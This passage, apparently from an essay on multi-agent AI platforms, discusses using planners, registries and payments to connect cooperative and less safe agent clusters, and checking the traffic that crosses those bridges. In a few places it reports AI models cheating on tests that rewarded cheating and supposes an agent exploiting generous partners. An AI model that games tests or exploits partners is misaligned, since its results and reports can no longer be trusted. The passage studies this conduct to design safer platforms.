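McKee and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitated the planner using only the players' latest choices and the round number. The chance that it recommended cutting a link between a cooperator and a defector rose from about 5% in the first round to 72% in the last. The rule worked as well as the trained planner, so a platform could use the approach without training anything. Cooperation fell when another program created about as many links without considering how players behaved, so extra links alone don't explain the success.

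Separating cooperators from defectors worked better in Shirado and Christakis (2020), *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, the study on which McKee and colleagues based the separation strategy they tested. Bots joined groups of people and intervened in their choice of partners, and cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%. The two experiments differed in more than their advice, so the comparison in the table doesn't show that separation always works less well.

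AI agents might not respond as people did. Under the planner, defectors never earned less on average than cooperators, so short-term gain can't fully explain why people cooperated. McKee and colleagues suggest that a sense of fairness or a wish to conform played a part. An agent instructed to maximise its earnings might take advantage of its generous partners. But some models do respond to their peers without being rewarded for it. In Ozer and colleagues' experiment, models cheated less when they had an honest peer, even though the tests still rewarded cheating.

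Some later planners distribute resources instead of recommending links. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) trains one for a game in which people receive resources and either return them with interest or keep them. The planner penalised defectors only temporarily. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) trains a similar planner for simulated players on networks, then reduces it to rules based on the available resources and each player's number of links. An agent platform could allocate jobs or computing power this way.

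Registries already recommend partners whenever they rank search results. The order could have a large effect, since models in *Magentic Marketplace* favoured the first proposal they received. A registry could therefore introduce agents that would gain from linking but are stuck in separate clusters. Introductions couldn't hold the six-agent ring together, because the strong agents would still lose by accepting them.

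### Which agents should hold the bridges

When links can also spread harm, it matters which agents link across types. *Network Formation and Heterogeneous Risks* models links between financial firms. In its model, a risky firm benefits from linking to a sound one but imposes costs on the sound firm and its other contacts.

The example with ten agents of each type shows how payments can keep bridges in place even when they do harm overall. Each strong agent without a bridge gains 1.5 units from the two bridges. Suppose faulty code also crosses the bridges and harms every strong agent by the same amount. If that harm exceeds 1.5 units per agent, the strong agents without bridges would be better off if the bridges disappeared. Above 2.24 units, the bridges lower total value. Yet the agents that hold them will keep them as long as the payments cover their own losses, so the payer has to watch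 what happens to the rest of the cluster.

On the safer side, the best candidate for the bridge is an agent that behaves well whatever its partners do, like the models in Ozer and colleagues' experiment that almost never cheated. It should probably not be a hub, because hubs had so much influence in Passaro and colleagues' simulations. An agent at the edge would provide the same benefit as a hub if distance doesn't reduce the value of an indirect connection. If value does fade with distance, a central agent would spread more of the benefit and more of the harm.

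The best agent to bridge from the less safe cluster is one that cheats only some of the time. But a single bridge leaves it with its old partners, who may influence it more than the new one does. McKee and colleagues' planner went further and broke up the links between defectors. Bridges that leave the clusters largely intact may therefore work when agents differ in capability. Less safe agents may do better spread out, each with several safer partners and no less safe ones.

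With only a few bridges, an operator can also check everything that crosses them much more thoroughly than it could check all the traffic in a fully mixed network. It could let test results and corrections through automatically, hold code and instructions until a separate check clears them, and stop paying for a bridge whose traffic keeps failing that check.
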